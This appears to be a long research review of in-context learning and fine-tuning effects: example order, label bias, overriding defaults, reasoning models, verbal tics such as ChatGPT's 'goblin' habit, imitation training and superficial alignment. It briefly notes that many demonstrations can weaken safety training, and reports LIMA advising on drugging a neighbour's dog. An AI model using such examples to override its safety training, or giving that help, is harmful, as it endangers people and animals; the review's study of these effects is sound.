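Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, compared the effects of reordering examples and replacing them. For each task, they built ten sets of examples, put each set in ten orders, and tested every prompt on the same 500 questions. They used GPT-5-nano and open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. On average, the standard deviation of accuracy was 2.0 points across orders and 2.3 points across sets. Order therefore mattered nearly as much as the choice of examples, though both effects were small. Some of this variation may be chance, since each prompt was tested on only 500 questions.

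Two of the classification tasks also appear in Lu and colleagues' study, which allows a rough comparison over time:

| Models | Study | News topics (AG News) | Encyclopedia topics (DBPedia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.1–1.5 billion parameters | Lu and colleagues | 7.3–11.9 | 2.5–12.5 |
| GPT-3, 2.7 billion | Lu and colleagues | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | Lu and colleagues | 1.7 | 0.9 |
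| Newer models, average | Li and colleagues | 2.7 | 2.7 |

The numbers are standard deviations of accuracy in percentage points. In the older results, both the order and the choice of examples varied, but the newer study found that the two kinds of change had similar effects on both tasks. The number of demonstrations also differs. Even so, small models have clearly become steadier since GPT-2. But on these two tasks, the newer models are no steadier on average than the largest GPT-3 was, and GPT-5-nano varied more with order than most of the open models.

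It is still hard to predict which order will work. The best order for school-level word problems was no better than a random one for competition mathematics. Li and colleagues recommend testing several orders on one's own data. For classification, trying 16 to 32 orders was enough to find one with over 98% of the best order's accuracy, and about 250 labelled test cases were enough to choose between them.

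Adding more demonstrations sometimes makes their order matter less. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) used demonstrations to detect illicit promotion and measured performance with F1, a score that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. In one setting, the standard deviation of F1 across orders fell from 1.5 points with 16 demonstrations to 0.6 with 64, but in another it was still 1.6 with 64. Grouping the demonstrations by label noticeably reduced accuracy once there were 32 or more, so mixing the labels is worthwhile even in a long prompt.

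de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, reached a broader conclusion in a study from Microsoft and the University of York. As examples became more numerous, accuracy stopped depending on how they were distributed, which model was used, or the style of the prompt. According to TechTalks' *Is LLM in-context learning real learning?*, the study collected 1.8 million predictions from four models, including GPT-4o, on nine formal tasks, such as deciding whether a string of digits has an even number of zeros. Performance often peaked at 50 to 100 examples. With enough of them, prompts whose instructions were nonsense, such as "Every zumpus is a shumpus", did nearly as well as prompts with real instructions.

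Accuracy still suffered when new inputs differed in structure from the examples, especially when the examples spelled out their reasoning step by step. This under-generalization shows that a long prompt can make the arrangement of examples unimportant without teaching the model a rule that works on unfamiliar cases.

### Very short prompts and small models

A prompt with a single demonstration can't be balanced, because it shows only one label. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) studied this case with five open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, on two datasets with two labels and one with three (entailment, contradiction and neutral). The label of the single demonstration made a statistically significant difference on at least one dataset for every model except Mistral-7B.

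Even without examples, Llama-3.2-3B gave some labels too often on the three-label task, and at least 26% of its answers would have had to change to match the true mix of labels. That figure was 28% after one entailment example and 61% after one neutral example. Entailment examples gave the best results in most cases. Simple label copying wouldn't predict this, because examples of every label should then do about equal harm on a balanced test. Dikaios and colleagues do not know the reason.

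They also conclude that a few examples are often enough, but this fits some of their models better than others. Llama-3.1-8B did best with one example. Phi-4-mini collapsed to a single label on the three-label task with up to five examples, but with fifteen its F1 score was 0.81, close to the best model's and far above its 0.51 with none. The researchers did not vary the order of the examples. They scored answers by comparing label probabilities, so free-form replies might be less affected.

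Adding examples can sharply reduce the accuracy of models that process images as well as text. Rostami (2026), in *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?*, asked Qwen2-VL-2B to sort photographs into four categories. It was right 94% of the time with no examples and 38% with 64 correctly labelled ones. LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B fell from 72% to below the 25% expected from guessing. The models still gave valid labels, so more lenient scoring would not have raised their accuracy. Some models resisted the collapse, but Rostami also observed it in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model in 2025.

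Rostami located the fault by adding small trainable modules to different parts of a network. A module covering the early and middle layers and the component that passes image information to the language model raised accuracy on an invented labelling rule from 39% to 91% with sixteen demonstrations. An equally large module in the late layers did not fix the fault, so the problem seems to arise when the model combines the images with the examples, before it produces the final word.

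### Which effects remain

The effect of instruction wording on average accuracy has shrunk the most, at least for chat models whose answers are scored by meaning. Example order also matters much less than it did in early GPT-3, where it caused 40-point swings, though a couple of points can still decide a close comparison between two prompts. Li and colleagues tested GPT-5-nano but not the full-size GPT-5, so how much order matters in the strongest models of late 2026 is an open question.

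Label bias is the most persistent of these problems in small models that choose from a fixed list with only a few demonstrations. The extreme case is a prompt whose labels are all the same, as in Liu's experiments with "cat" and "dog". A company that sorts complaints with such a model can check for the bias by running a few hundred past complaints through the prompt and comparing the mix of predicted labels with the true mix. If "urgent" comes out too often, calibration may fix it. If the mix is right but individual answers are wrong, the model has probably inferred the wrong task, and the examples need to change.

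## How many examples does it take to override a model's defaults?

Examples of a new behaviour in a prompt do not always change what a model does. In the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule, a model dropped its strong preference for lists only after a second plain reply. A default reinforced by more training may take dozens of examples to override, and in some experiments the old behaviour never disappeared completely.

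### Adding up the evidence

The calculation is easiest with odds. Each demonstration multiplies the odds of the new behaviour by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that demonstration if the new behaviour is wanted, divided by its probability if the default applies. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + n × average log likelihood ratio

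Suppose the odds start at 1,000 to 1 in favour of the default behaviour, and each demonstration is twice as likely under the new behaviour as under the default. Ten demonstrations multiply the odds of the new behaviour by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which is just enough to overturn the default.

| Demonstrations | Odds, new behaviour to default | Probability of the new behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
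| 5 | 32 to 1,000 | 3% |
| 9 | 512 to 1,000 | 34% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1,000 | 51% |
| 11 | 2,048 to 1,000 | 67% |
| 15 | 32,768 to 1,000 | 97% |

Every demonstration adds the same amount to the log odds, but the probability follows an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid. The first five demonstrations raise it by only three percentage points, and the next ten raise it by 94. If the software always picks the more probable answer, the output stays the same for nine demonstrations and switches at the tenth. A developer who stopped at nine would think the examples had no effect. This abrupt switch may help explain why Liu saw Qwen3-8B's accuracy fall from 42% to zero between seven and eight one-sided labels.

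The number of examples needed depends heavily on how strongly each one favours the new behaviour. If each favours it by 2 to 1, twenty are enough to overturn a default that starts a million to one ahead. At 1.1 to 1, it would take 73 to overturn a default that starts only 1,000 to 1 ahead.

### Flipped labels

A common test of whether examples override a model's defaults is to swap familiar labels, so that favourable reviews are labelled "negative" and unfavourable ones "positive". The model then has to choose between the usual meaning of the words and the rule in the examples. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, tried this on six tasks, one of which used film reviews, with sixteen examples per label. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the flipped examples would score well below the 50% expected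 from guessing.

The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% with normal labels to 22.5% with flipped ones. Small models hardly changed their answers, and even the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy fell only to about chance. Large models presumably had stronger associations to overcome, so they must have drawn much more evidence from each example.

Training models to follow instructions made their defaults harder to override. When the examples had flipped labels, the accuracy of Google's PaLM, measured against the correct labels, fell as low as 31%, which shows that it often followed the examples. The accuracy of its instruction-trained version, Flan-PaLM, never fell below chance. Flan-PaLM was better than PaLM at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", so it had not become worse at using examples in general. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language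 models* (2023) reports that further training on tasks with arbitrary labels restored the ability to follow flipped labels, although the training data contained none.

*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) questions whether even large models can completely override their defaults. The researchers tested LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models with every number of examples from zero to as many as fit in the prompt, and measured the models' probabilities as well as their answers. The models followed flipped labels more often than chance, but they were less certain than with normal labels, and this gap levelled off instead of closing as examples were added. Explaining the flip in words helped when there were few examples but made no difference when there were many.

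The same models learned to tell which of two researchers had written a private message, a task they could not have seen in pre-training. They also learned arbitrary labels faster than flipped ones, which suggests that the hard part was overriding an old association.

Kossen and colleagues also changed the rule partway through a prompt. After equal numbers of normal and flipped examples, the models' predictions favoured whichever rule had come last. Like GPT-3's recency bias, this result doesn't fit the formula, which leaves out order. It gives developers a reason to put examples of the new behaviour close to the question.

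All these models are old, and later work has not settled how well small models can follow a flipped rule. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models matched the flipped labels on two sets of film reviews 52% and 53% of the time, about the same as guessing.

### Fitting a curve to the examples

If models weigh examples roughly as Bayes' rule requires, a few measurements should predict the effect of many more examples. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a formula for this:

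P(next example | n examples) = Σ ρₘ Pₘ^(Kn+1) / Σ ρₘ Pₘ^(Kn)

The sums run over the tasks the model might be facing. For each task m, ρₘ is its prior probability and Pₘ is the probability of an example of the kind shown under that task. K measures how efficiently the model learns from examples. If K is 0.5, for instance, two examples count as one.

Arora and colleagues fitted this formula to seven instruction-trained models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Its average error, relative to the probabilities it was meant to match, was 16.3%. Three formulas that assume nothing about Bayesian reasoning had errors of 16.0% to 16.8%, so the good fit is weak evidence that the models are Bayesian, as the researchers acknowledge. The Bayesian formula predicted better than the others in small models that the researchers trained on artificial text. When fitted to the first 5% of each curve, it predicted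 the rest with an error of 4.9%, compared with 6.2% for the best alternative.

Its terms also help show what fine-tuning changes. The artificial text came from five sources, and the researchers fine-tuned the models on only one of them. After enough fine-tuning, the estimated prior shifted abruptly toward that source, and larger models needed more fine-tuning before this happened. A comparison of the base and instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B suggested that training had lowered the prior on unwanted behaviours without removing the ability to learn them from a prompt. A long run of examples can therefore weaken safety training too.

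In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues allow for each new example to add less than the one before:

log posterior odds = b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the log prior odds, N is the number of examples, γ is the evidence from the first example, and α sets how quickly later examples lose their effect. When α is zero, this reduces to the simple formula. If α were 0.5, the default in the table above would take about 100 examples to overturn instead of ten, and a default of a million to one would take about 400 instead of twenty. These values are only illustrative, but they show how many more examples it can take to override a strong default when each new example adds less evidence.

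The researchers tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and checked it on two other models of similar size. Each question asked whether a statement was something the model would say, and the demonstrations gave the answers of a particular persona, such as someone who believes that life has no meaning. The probability of matching the persona followed an S-shaped curve once the researchers accounted for each additional demonstration adding less evidence. The pattern was similar when they shuffled the three labels in a sentiment test on financial news.

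Activation steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the network's internal state, could also change the default directly. Steering toward the persona reduced the number of examples needed, and steering away from it increased that number, as one would expect if steering changes the prior. The number of examples at which the persona became more likely than the default correlated at 0.97 with the formula's prediction.

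That is an impressive fit, but the researchers had already fitted the formula to the same persona at other steering strengths. Predicting values between known ones is easier than predicting the curve for a new task. The formula also describes averages over many prompts, so a single prompt may change the model's behaviour earlier or later than the formula predicts. A developer would have to measure at least part of the curve before using it to choose a number of examples.

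Each added example may provide less new evidence than the last, which could also explain part of the plateau that Kossen and colleagues saw, since a curve that rises ever more slowly can look flat by the time the prompt is full. This would not explain a gap that remained no matter how many examples a longer prompt held.

### Which defaults change easily?

Layout and length seem to be the easiest defaults to override. One demonstration corrected most of the formatting errors in two of the audio models that Piao and colleagues tested. The small model trained by Li, Zeller and colleagues copied the length of its examples.

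One possible reason, based on the formula, is that a reply written entirely in capital letters is very unlikely under a model's normal behaviour, so a single one is strong evidence that the prompt calls for capitals. A favourable review labelled "negative" might just be a mistake, so it is weaker evidence of the intended rule. Layout also varies constantly between documents, while the word "negative" nearly always means the same thing, so a model probably starts with a weaker preference about layout than about the word's meaning.

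Overriding a model's expectations about the world can take more examples. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about altered pictures, such as a peacock with three legs. Models often answered "2" because peacocks normally have two legs. The demonstrations paired other pictures, some altered and some normal, with correct answers to the same kind of question.

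With sixteen demonstrations, the largest Qwen3-VL model (235 billion parameters) gained 27.2 percentage points on the altered pictures and 2.9 on normal ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on altered pictures and lost 1.6 on normal ones. If the examples had mainly taught the answer format, the gains should have been about equal on both kinds of picture. The two larger models were still improving between 16 and 32 demonstrations.

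On the hardest task, counting legs, the 32-billion-parameter model gained 32.6 points on altered animals but lost 7 on normal ones. It had apparently learned to rely less on what it knew about animals, but it didn't always count well enough to make up for that. This is a mild over-generalization, because relying on that knowledge had been useful for normal animals. Models with four and eight billion parameters gained less overall, and their gains were less concentrated on altered pictures.

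Values and personality may be even harder to change. Bigelow and colleagues used up to 128 examples to trace the full change in persona, and chose personas they expected models to adopt within that number. However, no direct comparison supports a firm ranking of how hard layout, facts and values are to change. The experiments used different models and measured different things, and a weakly held fact could well be easier to override than a heavily trained formatting habit.

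### Prompts with a hundred examples

Longer prompts now let researchers test far more examples than early studies could. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested up to 128 examples in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*. On classification tasks, such as sorting banking questions by topic, accuracy generally kept improving as they added more.

Worked solutions to mathematics problems were less reliable as demonstrations. More solutions often made models without a separate reasoning step worse, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, mostly improved. On geometry, Qwen3-14B's accuracy stayed at 65% to 66% from 16 to 64 demonstrations and rose to 73% with 128. It also wrote 24% less reasoning with 128 than with 16.

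The researchers then tested whether the models used the methods in the solutions. They kept every question and final answer but replaced every solution with the first demonstration's. With sixteen demonstrations, this made almost no difference to Qwen3-14B's accuracy. With 128, accuracy dropped from 73.1% to 70.6%. The correct solutions therefore helped somewhat beyond their format and answers, but most of the accuracy did not depend on them.

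Choosing examples that resembled the question improved performance on sorting banking questions but harmed it on mathematics and detective stories. Two geometry problems can use nearly the same words but need different methods, so more examples on the right topic can be evidence for the wrong method. In the formula, their contribution would be negative.

The gains also varied between models. GPT-5.2's accuracy on geometry was about 76% with both 16 and 128 demonstrations, but its accuracy on detective stories rose from 80.5% to 85.7%. The published comparisons start at 16 demonstrations, so they don't show whether 16 are better than none.

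### Do examples make reasoning models worse?

DeepSeek warned in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that examples in the prompt consistently lowered the performance of its reasoning model R1, and advised users to describe the problem and the output format without giving examples.

Poor examples might have caused the drop in accuracy, since many standard demonstrations date from weaker models. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, tested this with detailed solutions written by R1. For each question, they retrieved the most similar problems from a collection of 114,000. Accuracy still fell in all five models they tested, the largest of which had 32 billion parameters. On problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, one demonstration lowered accuracy by about 6 to 16 percentage points, and three lowered it by as much as 35 points. On the science questions of GPQA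 Diamond, three demonstrations lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points.

The models often copied steps from a similar problem that needed a different solution. One competition question asked how to choose chairs so that no chosen chair had chosen chairs on both sides. The example had a rule against adjacent pairs, and the model applied it even though the question only forbade three in a row. The model missed the useful method in the example, which was to list the forbidden arrangements. Wang, Liang and colleagues recovered some of the lost accuracy by removing the examples before the model wrote its final answer, but accuracy was still lower than with no examples.

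Other comparisons show that the effect depends on the task. *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) tested R1 on sorting product reviews into five levels of sentiment. *Absurd World* (2026) used reasoning puzzles set in absurd versions of everyday situations. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) tested GPT-5 on predicting which of two research ideas would do better.

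| Model | Task | Accuracy without examples | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Sentiment of product reviews | 76.8% | 91.3% (30 examples) |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Absurd puzzles | 100% | 88–98%, depending on the rules |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | Comparing research ideas | 57.7% | 57.9% (3 examples) |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | Comparing research ideas | 61.1% | 60.4% (3 examples) |

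DeepSeek's warning is therefore too broad, even for R1. The boundary between a four-star and a five-star review is partly a convention, and examples can show a model where that boundary is. A competition problem already contains everything needed to solve it, so an example adds less and may lead the model toward the wrong method. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) similarly found that worked examples mainly helped strong models match the expected output format and rarely improved their reasoning.

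The risk persists in newer work. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (November 2026), a report on a new base model, found that demonstrations with longer reasoning generally improved scores on a standard mathematics test. On harder problems, demonstrations could limit how long the model reasoned, so the developers tested it without demonstrations. But two other base models, GLM-4.5-Air and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did much worse without them.

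Recent commercial models can still learn a lot from examples when they have little or no room to reason. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), GPT-6.1-Terra passed 80% accuracy at working out positions in a network of fruit names, using 32 examples and with its reasoning switched off. That result does not establish whether examples would help or harm the same model with its reasoning switched on. For a hard problem, a developer can start with DeepSeek's advice, then add examples and keep them only if accuracy improves on questions that don't closely resemble them.

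## How do phrases from training examples spread into a model's ordinary replies?

A phrase that a model learns in training, unlike one it copies from a prompt, can turn up in any later conversation. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as an expression or pattern that keeps recurring with little connection to what the conversation needs. The best-documented case is ChatGPT's overuse of the word "goblin", which began with a reward rather than human-written demonstrations. Written examples came in later, when OpenAI reused the model's own replies as training data.

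### Goblins in ChatGPT

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company checked its replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few replies asked colleagues to include them in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't look especially alarming at the time.

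The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that it was concentrated in replies that used Nerdy, a personality users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy added an instruction to be playful and enthusiastic. It was used in 2.5% of all ChatGPT replies but accounted for 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per reply with Nerdy as without it.

The instruction explains part of the difference, since a playful style makes mentions of goblins more likely. The reward OpenAI used in reinforcement learning explains more. It came from a scoring procedure meant to encourage the Nerdy personality. OpenAI staff used Codex, its coding agent, to compare replies to the same task with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the procedure tended to score the replies with creature words higher.

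That reward applied only when the Nerdy instruction was in the prompt, yet a third of the goblin mentions came from replies without it. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the words appeared with and without the instruction during training and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. The absolute increases could still differ greatly. If mentions rose from 1% to 5% of replies with the instruction, a proportional rise without it might be from 0.01% to 0.05%, which few users would notice.

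OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to other replies. The evidence is good, but it is indirect because the company did not report training the same model again without the faulty reward. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) has since studied this kind of transfer in controlled goblin experiments.

### From a rewarded reply to a training example

OpenAI describes a feedback loop with five steps:

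1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded replies contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. The word becomes more common in the replies that the model generates during training.
4. Developers use some of those replies as examples for fine-tuning.
5. The model becomes even more likely to use the word.

In the fourth step, replies that contain a side effect of the reward become fine-tuning examples. If a reply explains a programming error well and calls it a little goblin, fine-tuning makes both the explanation and the word "goblin" more probable, because nothing in the example marks the word as accidental. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, but most uses of "frog" were appropriate.

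A model that matches its training data exactly will keep a habit going but won't make it grow. If one training example in 1,000 mentions a goblin, about one reply in 1,000 will too. Growth requires some kind of selection. Suppose that in each round of training, replies with goblins are three times as likely as others to become examples for the next round. The odds of a goblin then triple each round, and after five rounds the share of replies with one has risen from 0.1% to about 20%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a modest preference can have a large effect when developers keep training on the results.

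OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking used creature words less often. The company also removed the reward that favoured these words and filtered examples containing them out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 used the words even more than GPT-5.4 had, although it never offered the Nerdy personality.

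The habit clearly no longer depended on the Nerdy instruction, but reused replies may explain only part of it. GPT-5.5's training may also have included the faulty reward, and OpenAI does not estimate how much each contributed.

OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt that bans mentions of goblins, pigeons and all other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request, as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice in the prompt and became public when OpenAI posted a Codex file on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

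An instruction like this suppresses the habit but leaves it in the weights. OpenAI published a command that removes the ban for users who want the model to mention goblins again. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) warn in *Antislop* that banning words in a prompt is unreliable and may backfire.

### Imitating another company's model

A model can also pick up habits from another model's replies. Developers often fine-tune a model on the output of a stronger one, because this is much cheaper than paying people to write examples. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested what such a model learns by fine-tuning GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations posted online.

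The imitation of style was nearly complete:

| Measure | LLaMA before | After 150 million tokens | A second ChatGPT reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Includes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Authoritative tone | 57% | 98% | 98% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's reply | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

The last column compares two ChatGPT replies to the same prompt, so it is roughly the closest match that imitation could achieve.

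The models' knowledge did not improve. On factual questions answerable from Wikipedia, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. Crowd workers still rated about 70% of the best imitation model's replies as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. In one case, the model explained a machine-learning method with the same overview, list and summary as ChatGPT, but nearly all of the content was wrong. Gudibande and colleagues suggest that training a model on answers it doesn't know may teach it to guess. If so, it also learns to guess in a confident tone.

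Narrow imitation worked better. The same 13-billion-parameter model scored 27 after fine-tuning on 6,000 synthetic questions and answers similar to those in the test. The examples could therefore improve its answers, but only if they closely matched the task.

Imitation on a much larger scale can improve performance more broadly. One version of Olmo 3, a model with public training data, was trained on about 2.3 million solutions, with written reasoning, from two stronger models. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured its accuracy on school mathematics at 92% after this stage, compared with 56% for the base model. But the base model already solved at least 94% of the problems when given sixteen attempts at each. On this test, the training mostly made the model reliable at solving problems it could already solve some of the time.

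Stock phrases seem to spread between companies' models in the same way. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) compared model-written text with collections of human writing. The phrase "testament to" occurred 222 times per million words in the models' English and 7 times per million in the human reference texts. It was common in instruction-trained models from several companies but rare or absent in base models. The study attributes this to companies training on text from each other's models. That is plausible, but companies may also reward similar prose independently, and phrase counts can't distinguish between the two explanations.

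### Stock disclaimers and refusals

Gudibande and colleagues found that models trained to imitate ChatGPT also learned to refuse requests in a similar way. This was one reason the models produced less toxic text as the researchers added more of ChatGPT's replies to the training data. The side effect is useful to a developer who wants the same limits, but less so to one who only wanted ChatGPT's layout.

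Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, measured which words change when developers turn a base model into a chat model. They had the chat model write a reply. For each token in the reply, they gave the base model the question and the reply up to that point, then checked how highly it ranked that token.

Across 1,000 prompts, the chat model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. In three model pairs, only 5% to 7% of tokens fell outside the top three. Many of these tokens set the reply's tone or structure, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", the last of which often introduced a final reminder. Others began an apology or a refusal.

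These figures understate the change. The base model was always given what the chat model had already written, and after "I'm sorry, but I cannot", almost any model will continue with a refusal. One different word near the start can decide whether the user gets any help, and Lin and colleagues found that the two models differed most at the beginning of replies.

The researchers then tried to get the same style from base models with a prompt alone. Their method, URIAL, uses a general instruction and three demonstrations. The sample replies acknowledge the question, give background, list the main points in detail, and end with a summary that includes safety disclaimers. With this prompt, the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B matched or outperformed their chat versions on 1,000 varied instructions. A few examples can therefore set a model's whole style of reply. A developer who ends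 every sample reply with a disclaimer should expect disclaimers on replies that don't need them.

### Does fine-tuning mainly teach style?

Lin and colleagues were testing the superficial alignment hypothesis from *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). According to this hypothesis, a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and later training mainly teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for the later training.

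Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 varied prompts with carefully chosen replies in a consistent style. In many of the replies they wrote themselves, the researchers acknowledged the question before answering it. People judged the resulting model, LIMA, at least as good as GPT-4 in 43% of comparisons, and at least as good as an OpenAI model trained with human feedback in 65%.

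Even a very small number of training examples seemed to affect LIMA's replies. The first version had no training examples of longer conversations and failed in 15 of 42 turns. After researchers added thirty sample dialogues, it failed in one of 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. The original training set also included 13 examples that refused a harmful request at least in part. LIMA responded safely to 80% of thirty sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. Zhou and colleagues did not test a version without the refusals, so some of this caution may have come from elsewhere.

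LIMA was worse at recognizing harm that the user only implied. When a user planned to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, the model recommended an antihistamine and described the tablets. Apparently, it had under-generalized from the refusals in its training data and not learned a rule that covered this case.

Later studies dispute the hypothesis mainly on abilities. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on either LIMA's 1,000 examples or 1,000 mathematics problems. The model trained on LIMA's examples scored 14.7% on a mathematics test, and the one trained on the problems scored 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers, it chose the LIMA-trained model's 84% of the time and the other model's less than 1% of the time. Like the crowd workers who rated ChatGPT's imitators, it favored the style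 of a helpful assistant. This weakens the original evidence for LIMA, which relied on the same kind of comparison.

Raghavendra and colleagues also separated format errors from reasoning errors. A hundred examples removed most of the format errors, while reasoning kept improving as they added thousands more. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) found a similar division. Giving base models only the superficial part of what alignment training teaches was enough for safety and for avoiding toxic language, but the models still fell short of fully trained ones on mathematics and on questions that invite common misconceptions.

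Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, defend the hypothesis by redefining it. They measure how difficult a task is by the length of the shortest computer program that reaches a given score:

C(task at score δ | model) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ using the model

The program can contain training examples, weight changes or a prompt, so its length puts several kinds of adaptation on one scale. Under their version of the hypothesis, access to a pre-trained model makes the shortest program much shorter for many difficult tasks. Nobody can compute the exact minimum length, but any working program gives an upper limit. The researchers found that 151 kilobytes, about the size of one small image, could be enough for strong performance on some tasks. Getting the best results from a model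 that had only been pre-trained typically took megabytes or gigabytes.

This is good evidence that adapting a model can take little information, but it doesn't show that the information is mostly about style. At roughly six characters per word, 151 kilobytes is about 25,000 words, enough for a short textbook on method. A tiny program could also change something important, such as whether a model refuses every medical question.

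The original claim holds up well for tone, layout and simple refusals, but poorly for reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) is consistent with this division. It reports that a one-billion-parameter model needed only a few examples to learn the required form, and that later reinforcement learning improved its reasoning. A hundred examples may therefore teach a model an unwanted opening phrase long before they teach it the intended skill.

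### How repetitive are the models?

Paech and colleagues collected 2,000 pieces of creative writing from Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model, and compared how often words and phrases appeared there and in human text. The name "Elara" was 85,513 times as common in the model's writing. Part of that excess comes from comparing fiction with ordinary text, because the study used general word frequencies as the baseline for single words. It compared phrases with human fiction, which is fairer, and found that variants of a heart hammering against someone's ribs were 1,192 times as common in the model's writing.

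Some models also overuse sentence patterns, with constructions of the form "It's not X, it's Y" appearing up to 6.3 times as often as in human writing. Models from the same family tended to overuse the same expressions, which differed from one family to another. This is consistent with the idea that the habits come from shared training data or methods, but it doesn't show which.

In their October 2026 review, Wu and colleagues found few comparable measurements for the newest models. Users of recent releases reported both persistent tics and clearer prose. Wu and colleagues also consider training on human preferences a plausible cause of overused words, though researchers have not settled the question.

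Models can also repeat ideas in different words. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) asked 25 models to write a metaphor involving time, fifty times each, and reported that the answers formed two main groups, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models. They also found repetition, with rivers in 80.5% of the answers, but they did not find a second main group. Weavers appeared in 13.6%, alongside many rarer comparisons. Time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

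Schaeffer and colleagues mainly criticize the original study's baseline, which was the similarity between answers to unrelated prompts. Such answers naturally have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt but expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs counted as highly similar by the original study's standard. Ordinary pairs of answers to one prompt met that standard two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remained. Neither study collected human answers, so neither can show whether people are much more original about time.

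### Tracing lost variety to training data

OpenAI could trace the goblins by searching for a word. A narrower range of ideas is harder to trace, but it can be done with Olmo 3 because its developers released the model at each stage of training. Karouzos and colleagues followed three versions, each with seven billion parameters. They generated sixteen answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The Think version learned from examples written by two models, while the Instruct version learned from a broader mix of sources. The RL-Zero version went straight to reinforcement learning, without written examples.

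| Version | Change after fine-tuning on examples | Change after preference training | Change after reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The changes are in percentage points of the base model's variety, averaged over fifteen tasks. Preference training uses pairs of better and worse replies.

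Instruct's fine-tuning started from the Think model after its first stage, and the broader data restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. This supports the idea that a model trained on a narrow set of authors learns a narrow range of answers. But the two datasets differed in other ways, such as whether the examples included written reasoning, and both versions ended up with about the same variety. The mix of examples seems to have affected when variety was lost more than how much remained.

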